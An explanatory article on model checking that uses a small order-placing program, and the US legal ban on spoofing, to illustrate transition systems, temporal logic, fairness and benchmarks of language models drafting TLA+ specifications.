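# Model checking: verifying that a system satisfies specified behavioural properties

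## What model checking is and what it can decide

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system, such as a circuit, a communication protocol or a computer program, behaves as its designers require. An engineer first writes a model, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the moves between them. The engineer then writes the requirement as a formula, and a program called a model checker searches the whole model for behaviour that violates the requirement. Baier and Katoen, in *Principles of Model Checking*, restrict the term to models with finitely many states, and most of the method's guarantees depend on that restriction.

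The problem is to decide whether M ⊨ φ, which reads "model M satisfies property φ". The name "model checking" comes from logic, where a "model" of a formula is any structure in which the formula is true. The system as described by M meets the requirement φ exactly when M is a model of φ.

A run of the checker can end in three ways. The checker may confirm that φ holds in M, or it may report that φ fails and return a counterexample, a behaviour of M that violates φ. It may also run out of memory because the model is too large, leaving open whether φ holds. Running out of memory is common because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in the system. Engineers tend to value counterexamples most, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) remark in *Model Checking* that some people use the method for its counterexamples alone.

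A "yes" from a model checker means only that the model satisfies the formula the engineer wrote. Baier and Katoen illustrate this with algorithms that keep two processes from using a shared resource at once. A useless algorithm that never lets either process use the resource would meet this requirement.

Model checking grew out of dissatisfaction with the hand-written mathematical proofs used to verify programs from the 1960s. Clarke and colleagues recall that even a short program might need a long proof. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", to reason about programs that run side by side and never stop. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, replaced the proof with an automatic search through a finite graph of states. Earlier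 tools had searched communication protocols in much the same way, but only for deadlocks and similar failures to make progress. Model checking caused confusion at first because logicians who studied programs usually asked whether a formula was true in at least one structure, and checking it in one given structure did not seem an interesting problem. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award, widely regarded as the most prestigious prize in computing (UT Austin, *ACM Turing Award Honors Founders of Automatic Verification Technology*, 2008). Baier and Katoen's textbook appeared in 2008.

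### A five-state order program

For example, a program might place orders on an exchange one at a time. An order "rests" while it waits on the exchange for another trader to accept it. A very coarse model of this program has five states.

| State | Label | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | ∅ (empty) | Idle, with no order on the exchange | s1, s2 |
| s1 | {order} | An order is resting | s1, s3, s4 |
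| s2 | {order, cancel_planned} | An order is resting, and the program already plans to cancel it before anyone accepts it | s2, s3, s4 |
| s3 | {filled} | Another trader has accepted the order | s0 |
| s4 | {cancelled} | The program has withdrawn the order | s0 |

A state is a snapshot of the system at one moment, limited to the details included in the model. This model leaves out prices and quantities, so two moments that differ only in price are the same state. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false in each state. This model has four: order, cancel_planned, filled and cancelled. The label of a state is the set of atomic propositions that are true in it.

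Together these make up a transition system: a set of states S, a relation → containing the possible steps, a set I of initial states (here only s0), a set AP of atomic propositions, and a function L that gives each state its label. The definition in Baier and Katoen also gives each step an action name, which matters when several components communicate but is unnecessary for a single program.

Three steps leave s1, and the model assigns them no probabilities, so the choice between them is nondeterministic. This choice covers both the behaviour of other traders, who may or may not accept the order, and the program's option to withdraw it. The choice at s0 between s1 and s2 represents the reasoning, omitted from the model, that leads the program to plan a cancellation. The checker must account for every choice, however unlikely.

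A path is a sequence of states linked by steps. One path of the order program begins

s0 s1 s1 s3 s0 s2 s4 s0 …

and its trace, the sequence of the labels along it, begins

∅ {order} {order} {filled} ∅ {order, cancel_planned} {cancelled} ∅ …

Every state in the table has at least one next state, so a complete path from s0 never ends. Infinite paths suit a trading program because it keeps reacting to the market rather than computing a final answer and stopping, and its requirements concern how it behaves throughout the run. On one of these paths, s0 s1 s1 s1 …, a single order rests for ever.

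A state is reachable if some finite path leads to it from an initial state. All five states of the order program are reachable within two steps. If the programmer removed the step s0→s2, s2 would still be in the set S, but it would be unreachable, so a rule against entering s2 would hold.

These definitions make "satisfies" exact for requirements about single traces. Such a requirement amounts to a set P of acceptable infinite traces. If Traces(M) is the set of traces that M produces from its initial states, then M satisfies P exactly when Traces(M) ⊆ P, so a single unacceptable trace makes M fail. The requirement "An order is never both filled and cancelled at the same moment" holds in the order program because no label contains both facts. The requirement "The program never has an order resting that it plans to cancel" fails, with the two-state counterexample s0 s2.

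### Spoofing and the state s2

The model separates s1 from s2 because United States law does. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Prohibited transactions* bans "spoofing" on regulated derivatives markets, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Congress added the provision in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. In a typical case, a trader places large buy orders to make demand look stronger than it is, waits for others to react, and cancels the orders before they execute.

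On this definition, the offence depends on the program's plan when it makes the bid. The program has therefore done what the statute describes as soon as it enters s2, even if another trader accepts the order quickly enough that the next state is s3. An order that moves from s1 to s4 does not fit the statute, because the program placed it in earnest and later withdrew it. State s2 matches the statute because the program can enter it only from s0, at the moment it places the order. If the model also had a step s1→s2, for a program that forms the plan while an honest order is already resting, reaching s2 would no longer show what the program intended when it made the bid.

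The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the statute, drew a similar line. Under its 2011 proposal, summarised in the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), spoofing required an intent to cancel the order before execution, and recklessness was not enough. Cancelling an order placed in a good-faith attempt to trade was not spoofing, but a single instance of spoofing was enough for a violation. *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Spoofing in Voice Brokered Swaps* describes the 2013 interpretation as controlling and quotes its passage on good-faith cancellations.

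The Futures Industry Association argued that, unless the Commission also required an intent to manipulate, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. The CFTC refused to read that requirement into the statute. The order program shows that the complaint is partly right. If we delete cancel_planned from the atomic propositions, so that only facts visible to the exchange remain, the paths s0 s1 s4 and s0 s2 s4 have the same trace, ∅ {order} {cancelled}. Removing s2 from the model altogether would not change its set of traces. Baier and Katoen show that systems with the same traces satisfy the same trace properties, so no requirement on visible traces can separate the program that spoofs from the one that does not.

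A neighbouring clause of the same statute bans "violating bids and offers", which the 2011 proposal explained as buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The CFTC proposed to require no intent for this violation, so labels that record prices would be enough to check the rule. To check for spoofing, the model needs a label about the program's plan, and whoever writes that label needs a definition of intent to justify it.

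### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing runs the real program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. Because it exercises the finished system, it can catch coding errors and manufacturing faults that no model contains. It covers only the runs that somebody performed, which are always few. Even the five-state order program has 1,266 paths of ten steps from s0, and 1,310,178 of twenty. A model checker looking for a forbidden state has to examine only the five states and the ten steps between them. The rarity of a fault also does not affect the checker's search. If the program chose s2 once in a million orders, a test of a thousand orders would miss it with probability about 0.999, but in the model s2 is one step from the start.

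The gap is widest when several processes run at once. In an example from Baier and Katoen, three processes share a number x. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. Despite these checks, x can fall below 0. Suppose x is 200 and the second process has just confirmed that x is above 0. If the third process resets x to 0 before the second subtracts, x becomes −1. Testing would reveal the error only if the events happened in that exact order, which might be very rare. Baier and Katoen also report that model checking found five unknown errors in a module of the controller for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and that a bug identical to one found this way escaped testing and caused a deadlock when the spacecraft was 96 million kilometres from Earth.

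Theorem proving establishes a property by mathematical deduction, usually with software that helps construct the proof or checks each step. Its great advantage is that one proof can cover infinitely many states, or a protocol with any number of participants. However, it takes human work, and Katoen notes in *Concepts, Algorithms, and Tools for Model Checking* that the tools usually demand considerable expertise. A model checker does not require its user to supply a proof, but in general it handles one fixed finite system at a time.

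A case study in Merz's tutorial *Model Checking* illustrates that limit. The Needham-Schroeder protocol lets two parties confirm each other's identity over an insecure network. It contained a serious flaw that went unnoticed for about 17 years, until a researcher found it with a model checker. Merz's model has two honest parties, who each take part in one run of the protocol, and an intruder who can store one message. The model checker SPIN found the attack in a fraction of a second. In the attack, Alice opens a conversation with the intruder, who uses her messages to impersonate her to Bob. Merz then added the sender's name to the second message, and SPIN confirmed all three security requirements. That result holds only for two honest parties with one run each, so the repaired protocol could still be insecure when runs overlap. For proofs of cryptographic protocols, Merz refers readers to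 research that uses theorem provers. He says limits of this kind are why people regard model checking as more a debugging technique than a verification technique. That view seems fair for a model this simplified, but it seems to understate what model checking can do for a circuit when the model includes all of its states.

Runtime monitoring checks a live system with a small program, called a monitor, that reads events as they happen and compares them with the property. The monitor needs no model of the system, so modelling mistakes cannot affect its result, but it covers only the steps the system has actually taken in one run. It also cannot refute a requirement that something must eventually happen, since the event may still come. In the order program, a monitor at the exchange would receive only orders, fills and cancellations, so it could not distinguish s1 from s2. A monitor inside the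 program could, if the program stored its plan where the monitor could read it.

### Why the model is finite

No general method can check programs directly, although that would be simpler than checking models of them. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property. The theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

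The theorem in this form concerns what a program computes from its inputs, whereas spoofing concerns what it does along the way. The argument carries over easily. Suppose an algorithm D could decide, for every trading program, whether it ever places an order that it already plans to cancel. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new trading program Q that works as follows:

1. Q simulates P on input x, without sending anything to the exchange.
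2. If the simulation ever finishes, Q forms a plan to cancel its next order and places that order.

Q spoofs exactly when P halts on x. Running D on Q would therefore reveal whether P halts on x. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, so D cannot exist. Methods can still succeed on many particular programs, but no single method can always finish and give the right answer for every program.

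The argument depends on Q having unlimited memory, since simulating P may need any amount of it. A finite transition system has only bounded memory. To find out whether a state is reachable, a checker starts from the initial states, follows every step to states it has not yet seen, and stops when it finds no new ones. It lists each state at most once, so with n states the search ends after at most n additions. In the order program, it starts with s0, finds s1 and s2, then s3 and s4, and the only step from either of those leads back to s0. The checker can handle requirements about infinite behaviour by looking for loops, because an infinite path through finitely many states must visit some state again.

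Having finitely many states is sufficient for model checking to be decidable, but not always necessary. Baier and Katoen warn that the problem is in general not computable for infinite-state systems, though timed automata are one exception. A timed automaton has infinitely many states because its clocks take real-number values, but one can sort those states into finitely many groups and check the groups instead.

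Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem never applies to an actual machine. A search through all of a machine's states is therefore guaranteed to end, but that guarantee is of little use if the search takes too long. A program with one megabyte of memory has up to 2 to the power 8,000,000 memory states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. In 2008 Baier and Katoen put the capacity of checkers that list states one by one at 10⁸ to 10⁹ states, and cited 10⁴⁷⁶ for special problems with more compact representations.

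So the engineer reduces the program to a smaller finite model, and part of the difficulty moves into that reduction. No algorithm can decide, for every program and finite model, whether the model covers everything the program does. If one could, applying it to the program Q above and a model that permits only idling and honest orders would again reveal whether P halts. The engineer has to ensure coverage some other way, for example by deriving the model from the code under rules that may add behaviour but never remove it. If the rules add behaviour, the checker may return a counterexample that the real program could never produce. Leaving behaviour out is worse, as Merz points out, because the simplification may hide the bug the engineer is looking for, and the checker will then report no error.

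## Building a model of the system

An engineer building a model has to decide where the system ends, which variables to keep, which facts to record as labels and how much happens in one step. Baier and Katoen describe finding the right level of detail as an art, especially when several components run concurrently.

### What goes into the model

For the order program, the system is the code that places and withdraws orders, and the environment is the exchange and the other traders. The engineer can take the system's steps from the code, but the model must also include every step the environment might take. The boundary between system and environment depends on the question being asked. To check whether the exchange matches orders correctly, the engineer would treat the exchange as the system and the order program as one of its many unpredictable customers.

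A variable belongs in the model if it appears in the property or affects what the system can do next. The order program's model leaves out prices, although the real program presumably looks at them before deciding what to do. Leaving them out is safe when checking whether the program can reach s2, because the model allows both options at s0 whatever the price. Keeping unnecessary variables can greatly increase the number of possible states. Baier and Katoen count 8,000,000 possible states for a program with ten locations, three yes-or-no variables and five variables that each hold a digit (10 × 2³ × 10⁵). Adding an array of 50 bits multiplies that number by 2⁵⁰.

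Labels limit which requirements the engineer can write, as cancel_planned showed, but they do not change the system's transitions. In a small circuit that Baier and Katoen describe, the engineer can leave an internal register out of the labels but must keep it in the state because the output depends on it.

A step in a transition system is indivisible, so nothing else can happen halfway through it. Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once, shows why this matters. Each process raises a flag to show that it wants the resource, and then sets a shared variable x that gives the other process priority. A waiting process may enter if the other's flag is down or if x gives it priority. Baier and Katoen show that the algorithm fails if the programmer swaps the two instructions:

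1. Process 2 sets x to give process 1 priority.
2. Process 1 sets x to give process 2 priority.
3. Process 1 raises its flag, finds the other flag down and enters.
4. Process 2 raises its flag and also enters, because x gives it priority.

If the engineer models the two instructions as a single step, their order makes no difference, this run disappears from the model, and the checker passes the faulty program. A step in the model should therefore do no more than the real system does without interruption, at least where the step touches anything that another component can read or change.

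### Unfolding a program into states

Programmers write instructions that act on variables rather than listing states one by one. Baier and Katoen represent such a program as a program graph. Its nodes, called locations, are points in the program. Each edge has a condition, called a guard, that must hold before the program can take the edge, and an action that may change the variables. The order program needs four locations and one yes-or-no variable, plan. All its guards are "true".

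| From | Action | Effect | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | place in earnest | plan := false | resting |
| idle | place in order to cancel | plan := true | resting |
| resting | wait | none | resting |
| resting | fill | plan := false | filled |
| resting | cancel | plan := false | cancelled |
| filled or cancelled | reset | none | idle |

To turn the graph into a transition system, we "unfold" it. A state becomes a pair ⟨ℓ, η⟩, where ℓ is the current location and η gives the current value of every variable. If the graph has an edge from ℓ to ℓ′ with guard g and action α, and g holds under η, then the transition system has the step

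⟨ℓ, η⟩ → ⟨ℓ′, Effect(α, η)⟩

where Effect(α, η) gives the values after the action. Four locations and two values of plan make eight pairs. Starting from ⟨idle, false⟩, the program can reach only five of them, and these are the states s0 to s4. For example, s1 is ⟨resting, false⟩ and s2 is ⟨resting, true⟩.

Guards are useful when the program must stay within a limit. Suppose it may hold at most two purchases. The engineer adds a variable, held, with values 0, 1 and 2, puts the guard held < 2 on both placing edges, and lets each fill add 1. There are now 24 pairs. The engineer must also add an edge on which the idle program sells everything when held = 2, because otherwise the model would stop there. With that edge, 11 of the 24 pairs are reachable.

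### Combining components

The usual way to combine independent components is interleaving. A state of the combined system is a pair of component states, and each step moves one component while the other stays unchanged. The components can step in any order, so the model covers any relative speed. Baier and Katoen justify this by noting that independent actions, such as x := x + 1 and y := y − 2, have the same result in either order or at the same moment.

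Unfolding each process separately and then interleaving the results produces an incorrect model when the processes share a variable. Suppose x is 3, one process doubles it and the other adds 1. The combined model then contains a state in which x is both 6 and 4. Combining the program graphs before unfolding avoids this, and x ends up as 7 or 8, depending on which process goes first.

Other components have to act together. In handshaking, two components share certain actions, and each shared action can occur only when both are ready for it. A finer model of the order program, without the variable plan, can use handshaking to describe the race between a cancellation and a fill:

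| Process | Steps |
|---|---|
| Program | idle –place→ live; live –request→ pending; live –fill→ idle; pending –fill→ idle; pending –confirm→ idle |
| Exchange | empty –place→ booked; booked –fill→ empty; booked –confirm→ empty |

The program requests a cancellation by taking the step "request" alone, and the two processes share the other three actions. While the request is pending, the exchange may confirm the cancellation or match the order with another trader first. Of the six pairs of states, only (idle, empty), (live, booked) and (pending, booked) are reachable. Under plain interleaving, all six would be reachable, including (idle, booked), where the exchange holds an order that the program has not placed.

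Clocked circuits need a stricter rule, under which every component takes a step at every tick. Baier and Katoen call this the synchronous product.

### Nondeterminism

In the state (pending, booked), the choice between "fill" and "confirm" is nondeterministic, because the engineer cannot predict the environment. Nondeterminism also lets an engineer check a design before it is finished. In one of Baier and Katoen's examples, two processes wait for the same lock and the model allows either to get it. The implementer might later serve them in order of arrival or latest first. If the two processes never hold the lock at the same time in any run of this model, the same is true under either rule, because a rule for choosing only removes possible runs.

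A requirement that fails in the open model may still hold in a more specific design. For example, the open model fails the requirement that every waiting process eventually gets the lock, because it contains runs in which the same process wins every time. A design that serves processes in order of arrival could still meet that requirement. Interleaving creates a similar problem, because it includes runs in which one component never takes another step. To exclude those runs, the engineer has to add a fairness assumption, which is that the system does not ignore a component for ever.

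### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

Some requirements concern how likely a behaviour is, and a nondeterministic model cannot answer them. A Markov chain replaces the open choices with probabilities. It has a set of states S with labels, an initial probability distribution and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. For every state s, these probabilities add up to 1:

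Σ P(s, s′) = 1, summing over all s′ in S.

The probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there.

A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps both kinds of choice. In each state an agent chooses one of the available actions, and P(s, α, s′) is the probability that action α then leads from s to s′. For each action available in s, these probabilities add up to 1. An MDP suits the order program well because it separates the program's decisions from those of other traders, which the five-state model mixed together. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

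| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | place in earnest | s1 |
| s0 | place in order to cancel | s2 |
| s1 | wait | s1 (0.7) or s3 (0.3) |
| s1 | withdraw | s4 (0.9) or s3 (0.1) |
| s2 | wait | s2 (0.7) or s3 (0.3) |
| s2 | withdraw | s4 (0.9) or s3 (0.1) |
| s3, s4 | reset | s0 |

"What is the probability that another trader accepts the order?" has no answer yet, because it depends on what the program does. A policy supplies the missing information. In the simplest case it is a function π that assigns one action to each state, and fixing it turns the MDP into a Markov chain with

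P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

If the program always waits, the order is still resting after n steps with probability 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 0, so another trader eventually accepts it with probability 1. If the program always withdraws at once, the probability of acceptance is 0.1. Every other policy gives a value between these two.

A policy may also use memory. Suppose the program waits once and then withdraws if the order is still resting. The probability of a fill is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. This policy chooses different actions on its first and second visits to s1, so the Markov chain needs a separate copy of s1 for each visit. In general, a policy with finitely many memory settings gives a finite chain in which each state pairs an MDP state with a memory setting. Baier and Katoen, who call policies "schedulers", also allow a policy to depend on the entire history, in which case the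 chain may be infinite.

Baier and Katoen point out that describing an environment with probabilities takes statistical experiments, and they recommend nondeterminism where no such data exist or where a guarantee has to cover every possible environment. For example, a fill rate measured in a calm market could be badly wrong in a panic.

### Where models come from

Engineers write many models by hand, which lets them leave out detail that doesn't affect the property being checked. But *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) reports that modelling a real system's code takes experts months to years, and that the code keeps changing in the meantime.

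Tools can also extract a model from the code. In 2008, Baier and Katoen cited groups at Microsoft and NASA that generated abstract models from programs in languages such as C and Java. An extracted model follows the code more closely, but the code contains little information about the environment, so the engineer still has to model that.

A third source is a log of what the system did, from which a learning algorithm infers states and steps. This works without access to the code, but the log contains only runs that took place. A model of the order program learned from the exchange's records also could not distinguish s1 from s2.

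More recently, researchers have used language models to draft system models. Most evaluations of these drafts use TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ model, called a specification, declares variables, their initial values and the actions that change them. The model checker TLC then searches the model's reachable states.

Two benchmarks start from descriptions in English. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 language models on material from 205 existing specifications. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC. The core of the evaluation used 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, assembled 403 specifications, each with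 named properties that TLC can check over the full reachable state space. The strongest language model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when the researchers supplied the interface names. Open models reached at most 1%.

*SysMoBench* sets a task closer to an engineer's work, which is to model eleven existing systems from their code. Cheng and colleagues score each model in four stages:

- Syntax: is the model valid TLA+?
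- Runtime: what share of its actions can TLC execute without an error?
- Conformance: what share of the actions in the real system's logs can the model reproduce?
- Invariants: what share of the properties written for that system hold in the model?

Cheng and colleagues tested four language models from 2025, allowed corrections after errors and kept the best of five attempts. The results depended heavily on the size of the system. On a spinlock, a simple device that makes threads wait their turn, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% at every stage, and the other three language models reached 80% on conformance. Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent, is about ten times as long. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the last two stages on this system, scoring 7.69% on conformance and 69.23% on invariants. Translating the code statement by statement raised these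 scores to 15.38% and 92.31%. When the language models were given only logs, the models they produced failed the runtime checks.

Most of the required properties held in the Etcd model (92% on invariants), but the model reproduced very little of what the real system did (15% conformance), so the invariant result is weak evidence about Etcd itself. Across the systems, the drafts violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, partly because of missing or incorrect fairness assumptions.

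The benchmark's developers later repeated the test with eleven newer language models and reported the results in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were mostly near 100%, but the leading language models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The developers found that the drafts often followed textbook descriptions of a protocol where the code did something else. They also report full conformance and invariant scores for Specula, an agent for writing TLA+ models. Because they built both the agent and the benchmark, independent results on other systems would be more convincing. Still, their claim suggests that language models may do better with specialised tools than the low averages indicate.

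### How a wrong model misleads

A model can lack behaviour that the real system has. Suppose the engineer wants to check that no trader ever accepts an order that the program plans to cancel. The five-state model violates this requirement, with the counterexample s0 s2 s3. If the engineer assumes that the program always withdraws such orders in time, and so leaves out the step s2→s3, the checker confirms the requirement. On the real exchange, however, other traders can still accept these orders.

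Handshaking makes this mistake easy to miss. In the two-process model, the engineer might forget that the program can receive a fill while its cancellation request is pending. Because "fill" is a shared action, omitting it from the program's side also prevents the exchange from filling the order, even though nobody changed the model of the exchange.

A model can also contain behaviour that the real system lacks. Suppose the engineer adds a step s4→s3, so that a trader can accept an order after it is withdrawn. The requirement "after a cancellation, there is no fill until the program places a new order" now fails with the counterexample s0 s1 s4 s3. If the exchange never fills a withdrawn order, the counterexample is a false alarm.

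The SIGOPS article describes both errors in a single machine-written model of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model kept both, which led to states that ZooKeeper can never enter. Each server also tracks the current election round. When a real server receives a message from a later round, it first updates its round number and then handles the message. The model blocked such messages, which removed behaviour that occurs in every election.

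A deliberate simplification can also introduce impossible behaviour. In Baier and Katoen's model of a railway crossing, a train can reach the road while the gate is still open, because the model leaves out how long anything takes. This counterexample is a false alarm if the real gate always closes before the train arrives, but otherwise it shows a real danger. The engineer needs a model that includes timing to find out which.

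For requirements on single traces, M satisfies P when Traces(M) ⊆ P. Omitting traces from the model can therefore cause only a false "yes", and adding traces can cause only a false "no". A false "no" comes with a run that the engineer can compare with the real system, but a false "yes" comes with no run to inspect.

Engineers can look for missing behaviour by checking whether the system's logs correspond to paths in the model, which is the idea behind the conformance score. A log from inside the order program containing the sequence s0 s2 s3 would reveal the missing step s2→s3. If no trader accepted such an order during logging, the faulty model would pass the check. The check cannot detect the extra step s4→s3, because adding a step to a model never stops it from reproducing a log.

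## Writing the property in temporal logic

Once the model exists, the engineer writes each requirement as a formula. Temporal logic can concisely describe many sets P of acceptable traces, as well as some requirements that cannot be defined by such a set. The formulas below use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

### Invariants, safety and liveness

An invariant is a condition Φ on single states that must hold in every reachable state. As a set of traces, it contains exactly the traces A₀A₁A₂… in which every label Aᵢ satisfies Φ. "The program never has a resting order that it plans to cancel" is an invariant, with Φ = ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned).

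Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered the correct PIN. In the order program, a similar requirement is "a fill comes only if an order was resting a moment earlier". This isn't an invariant, because the label {filled} is the same whether or not an order was resting a moment earlier.

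The requirement about fills is still a safety property. A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace in P. Here, ∅ {filled} is a bad prefix. Every invariant is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end at the first label that violates Φ.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of labels can be extended to a trace in P. "Every resting order eventually ends in a fill or a cancellation" is a liveness property because, whatever has happened so far, we can append {cancelled} followed by empty labels for ever. No finite run can refute it, so a counterexample must be infinite. Checkers report such a run as a "lasso", which *Model Checking for CTL* (Könighofer) describes as a finite path followed by a loop that repeats for ever.

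Many requirements mix the two kinds. "The order stays on the exchange until another trader accepts it or the program cancels it" has a safety part (the order doesn't vanish early) and a liveness part (one of the two endings happens). Baier and Katoen prove that every P splits in this way. Let closure(P) be the set of traces whose every finite beginning also begins some trace in P. Then

P = closure(P) ∩ (P ∪ all traces outside closure(P)).

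The set closure(P) is a safety property, because any trace outside it has a beginning that no trace in P shares, and that beginning is a bad prefix. The set in brackets is a liveness property, because every finite sequence can be extended to a trace in it. If the sequence begins some trace in P, that trace is such an extension. If it doesn't, every continuation lies outside closure(P) and so belongs to the set in brackets.

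### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single trace. It combines atomic propositions using ¬, ∧, ∨, → and four temporal operators.

| Formula | Reading | True at a position of the trace when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true one position later |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at this position or a later one |
| G φ | always | φ is true at this position and every later one |
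| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at this position or a later one, and φ is true at every position before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. The temporal operators X and U are enough, since F φ means "true U φ" and G φ means ¬F ¬φ. On the trace ∅ {order} {order} {filled} ∅ …, the formulas X order and F filled are true. The formula order U filled is false because neither order nor filled holds at the first position, but X(order U filled) is true.

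Operators can be nested. GF p means p holds infinitely often, and FG p means p always holds from some point on.

A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do, so a formula and its negation can both fail. In the order program, F filled fails because the program may cancel every order it places. Its negation, ¬F filled, also fails because another trader may accept an order. The failure of F filled therefore doesn't show that orders can never be filled.

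The ban on spoofing becomes G ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned). As before, it fails with the counterexample s0 s2.

The requirement that every order eventually ends becomes G(order → F(filled ∨ cancelled)). It also fails, because on the path s0 s1 s1 s1 … the order is never filled or cancelled. This kind of failure is common. For example, a two-state server model in Schmitz's *Basics of Model Checking* (2015) violates "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" because the server can repeat the request state for ever.

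### Fairness

An order that rests for ever may be an artefact of the model, which allows the program to cancel at every step but never forces it to. A fairness assumption excludes runs of this kind. Baier and Katoen distinguish three strengths, where an activity is "enabled" when the system could carry it out:

- Unconditional fairness: the activity occurs infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: if the activity is enabled infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often.
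- Weak fairness: if the activity is enabled without interruption from some point on, it occurs infinitely often.

Weak fairness for cancelling is enough to repair the requirement. If an order rests for ever, the program could cancel it at every moment and never does, so the assumption excludes the run. It excludes no other runs, because in all of them the program keeps returning to s0, where it has nothing to cancel. In this model the program can cancel exactly when an order is resting, so the engineer can write the assumption in LTL and put it in front of the requirement:

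(FG order → GF cancelled) → G(order → F(filled ∨ cancelled)).

This formula holds in the order program. The assumption concerns only the program's own code, and the programmer can make it true, for example by adding a timer that cancels any order after an hour.

Strong fairness for fills would be a much riskier assumption. It excludes the path that repeats s0 s1 s4 forever, on which another trader could accept each order but none ever does. Excluding this path and others like it makes GF filled hold. But a program that withdraws every order within milliseconds might never get a fill, which is what a spoofer wants. Fairness assumptions remove traces, so an unrealistic one can cause a false "yes", just as missing behaviour in the model can.

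Neither assumption rescues the ban on spoofing. After s0 s2, the program can cancel the order and carry on fairly, so the counterexample stands.

### Computation tree logic

A formula in computation tree logic (CTL) is true or false at a state rather than on a trace. The possible futures of a state form a tree, which branches wherever the system has more than one possible next state. Every temporal operator in CTL comes with a quantifier over the paths from the current state, either A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path").

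| Formula | Meaning | Example in the order program |
|---|---|---|
| EX φ | some next state satisfies φ | EX filled holds in s1 and s2 |
| AX φ | every next state satisfies φ | AX idle holds in s3 and s4 |
| EF φ | some path reaches a state satisfying φ | EF filled holds in all five states |
| AF φ | every path reaches a state satisfying φ | AF filled holds only in s3 |
| EG φ | φ holds throughout some path | EG order holds in s1 and s2 |
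| AG φ | φ holds throughout every path | AG EF idle holds in all five states |

Here idle abbreviates ¬order ∧ ¬filled ∧ ¬cancelled, which is true only in s0. CTL also has A(φ U ψ) and E(φ U ψ). A model satisfies a CTL formula if all its initial states do.

AG EF idle means that the program can return to idle from any state it can reach. The property holds even though an order may rest forever, because it requires only that a path back to idle exists, not that the program ever takes it.

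The path quantifier is easy to get wrong. AG(order → AF(filled ∨ cancelled)) fails in the order program for the same reason as its LTL counterpart. If the engineer writes EF instead of AF, the formula holds, because a resting order can always end. Similarly, in Schmitz's server model, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" holds if "eventually" means "on some branch". Everyday English doesn't separate "on some branch" from "on every branch". Könighofer's students translate two sentences about a coffee machine that both use "always eventually". "The error state is always eventually reachable" is AG EF, while "Ten cups of coffee are always eventually served" requires the event to happen repeatedly on every path.

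### What each logic leaves out

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF idle. If some LTL formula φ were, the order program would satisfy φ, because it satisfies AG EF idle. Deleting all four steps from s1 and s2 to s3 and s4 gives a smaller program in which a placed order never progresses. This program has only two traces, and both are traces of the original. Baier and Katoen show that removing traces never breaks a requirement on single traces, such as φ, so the smaller program would also satisfy φ. But it can't return to idle after placing an order, so it doesn't satisfy AG EF idle, which contradicts the equivalence.

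In the other direction, no CTL formula is equivalent to FG p. Suppose a simpler trading program has a budget, the number of orders it may still place. While idle, it can stay idle or, if its budget is above zero, place an order. An order lasts one step, after which the program is idle again with any smaller budget. FG idle holds for every finite budget, because the program can place only finitely many orders.

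Könighofer uses a model of this shape, with a budget of one, to rule out AF AG p as a translation. The program can stay idle forever without using its one trade, and that path never reaches a state from which all futures are idle. AF EG p also fails as a translation because it is too weak. A program with an unlimited budget satisfies AF EG idle immediately because it can stay idle forever, but it can also trade forever, which violates FG idle.

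Ruling out every other CTL formula takes a longer argument. Fix a number n, and let the program with the unlimited budget either keep it after an order or drop to any budget up to n. No CTL formula with n nested temporal operators can distinguish an idle program with budget n from an idle program with an unlimited budget. The proof goes by induction:

1. A formula without temporal operators depends only on the current label, so it has the same value for every budget.
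2. Suppose that formulas with d nested operators have the same value for all budgets of d or more, including the unlimited one, both while the program is idle and while an order is resting.
3. One more operator asks about the paths from the current state. A program with budget d + 1 or more can match any path of the unlimited program. Where the unlimited program keeps trading, the other can stay idle, since by step 2 the extra trading visits no state that looks new. Where the unlimited program drops to a budget below d, the other can drop to the same budget.
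4. So formulas with d + 1 nested operators have the same value for all budgets of d + 1 or more.

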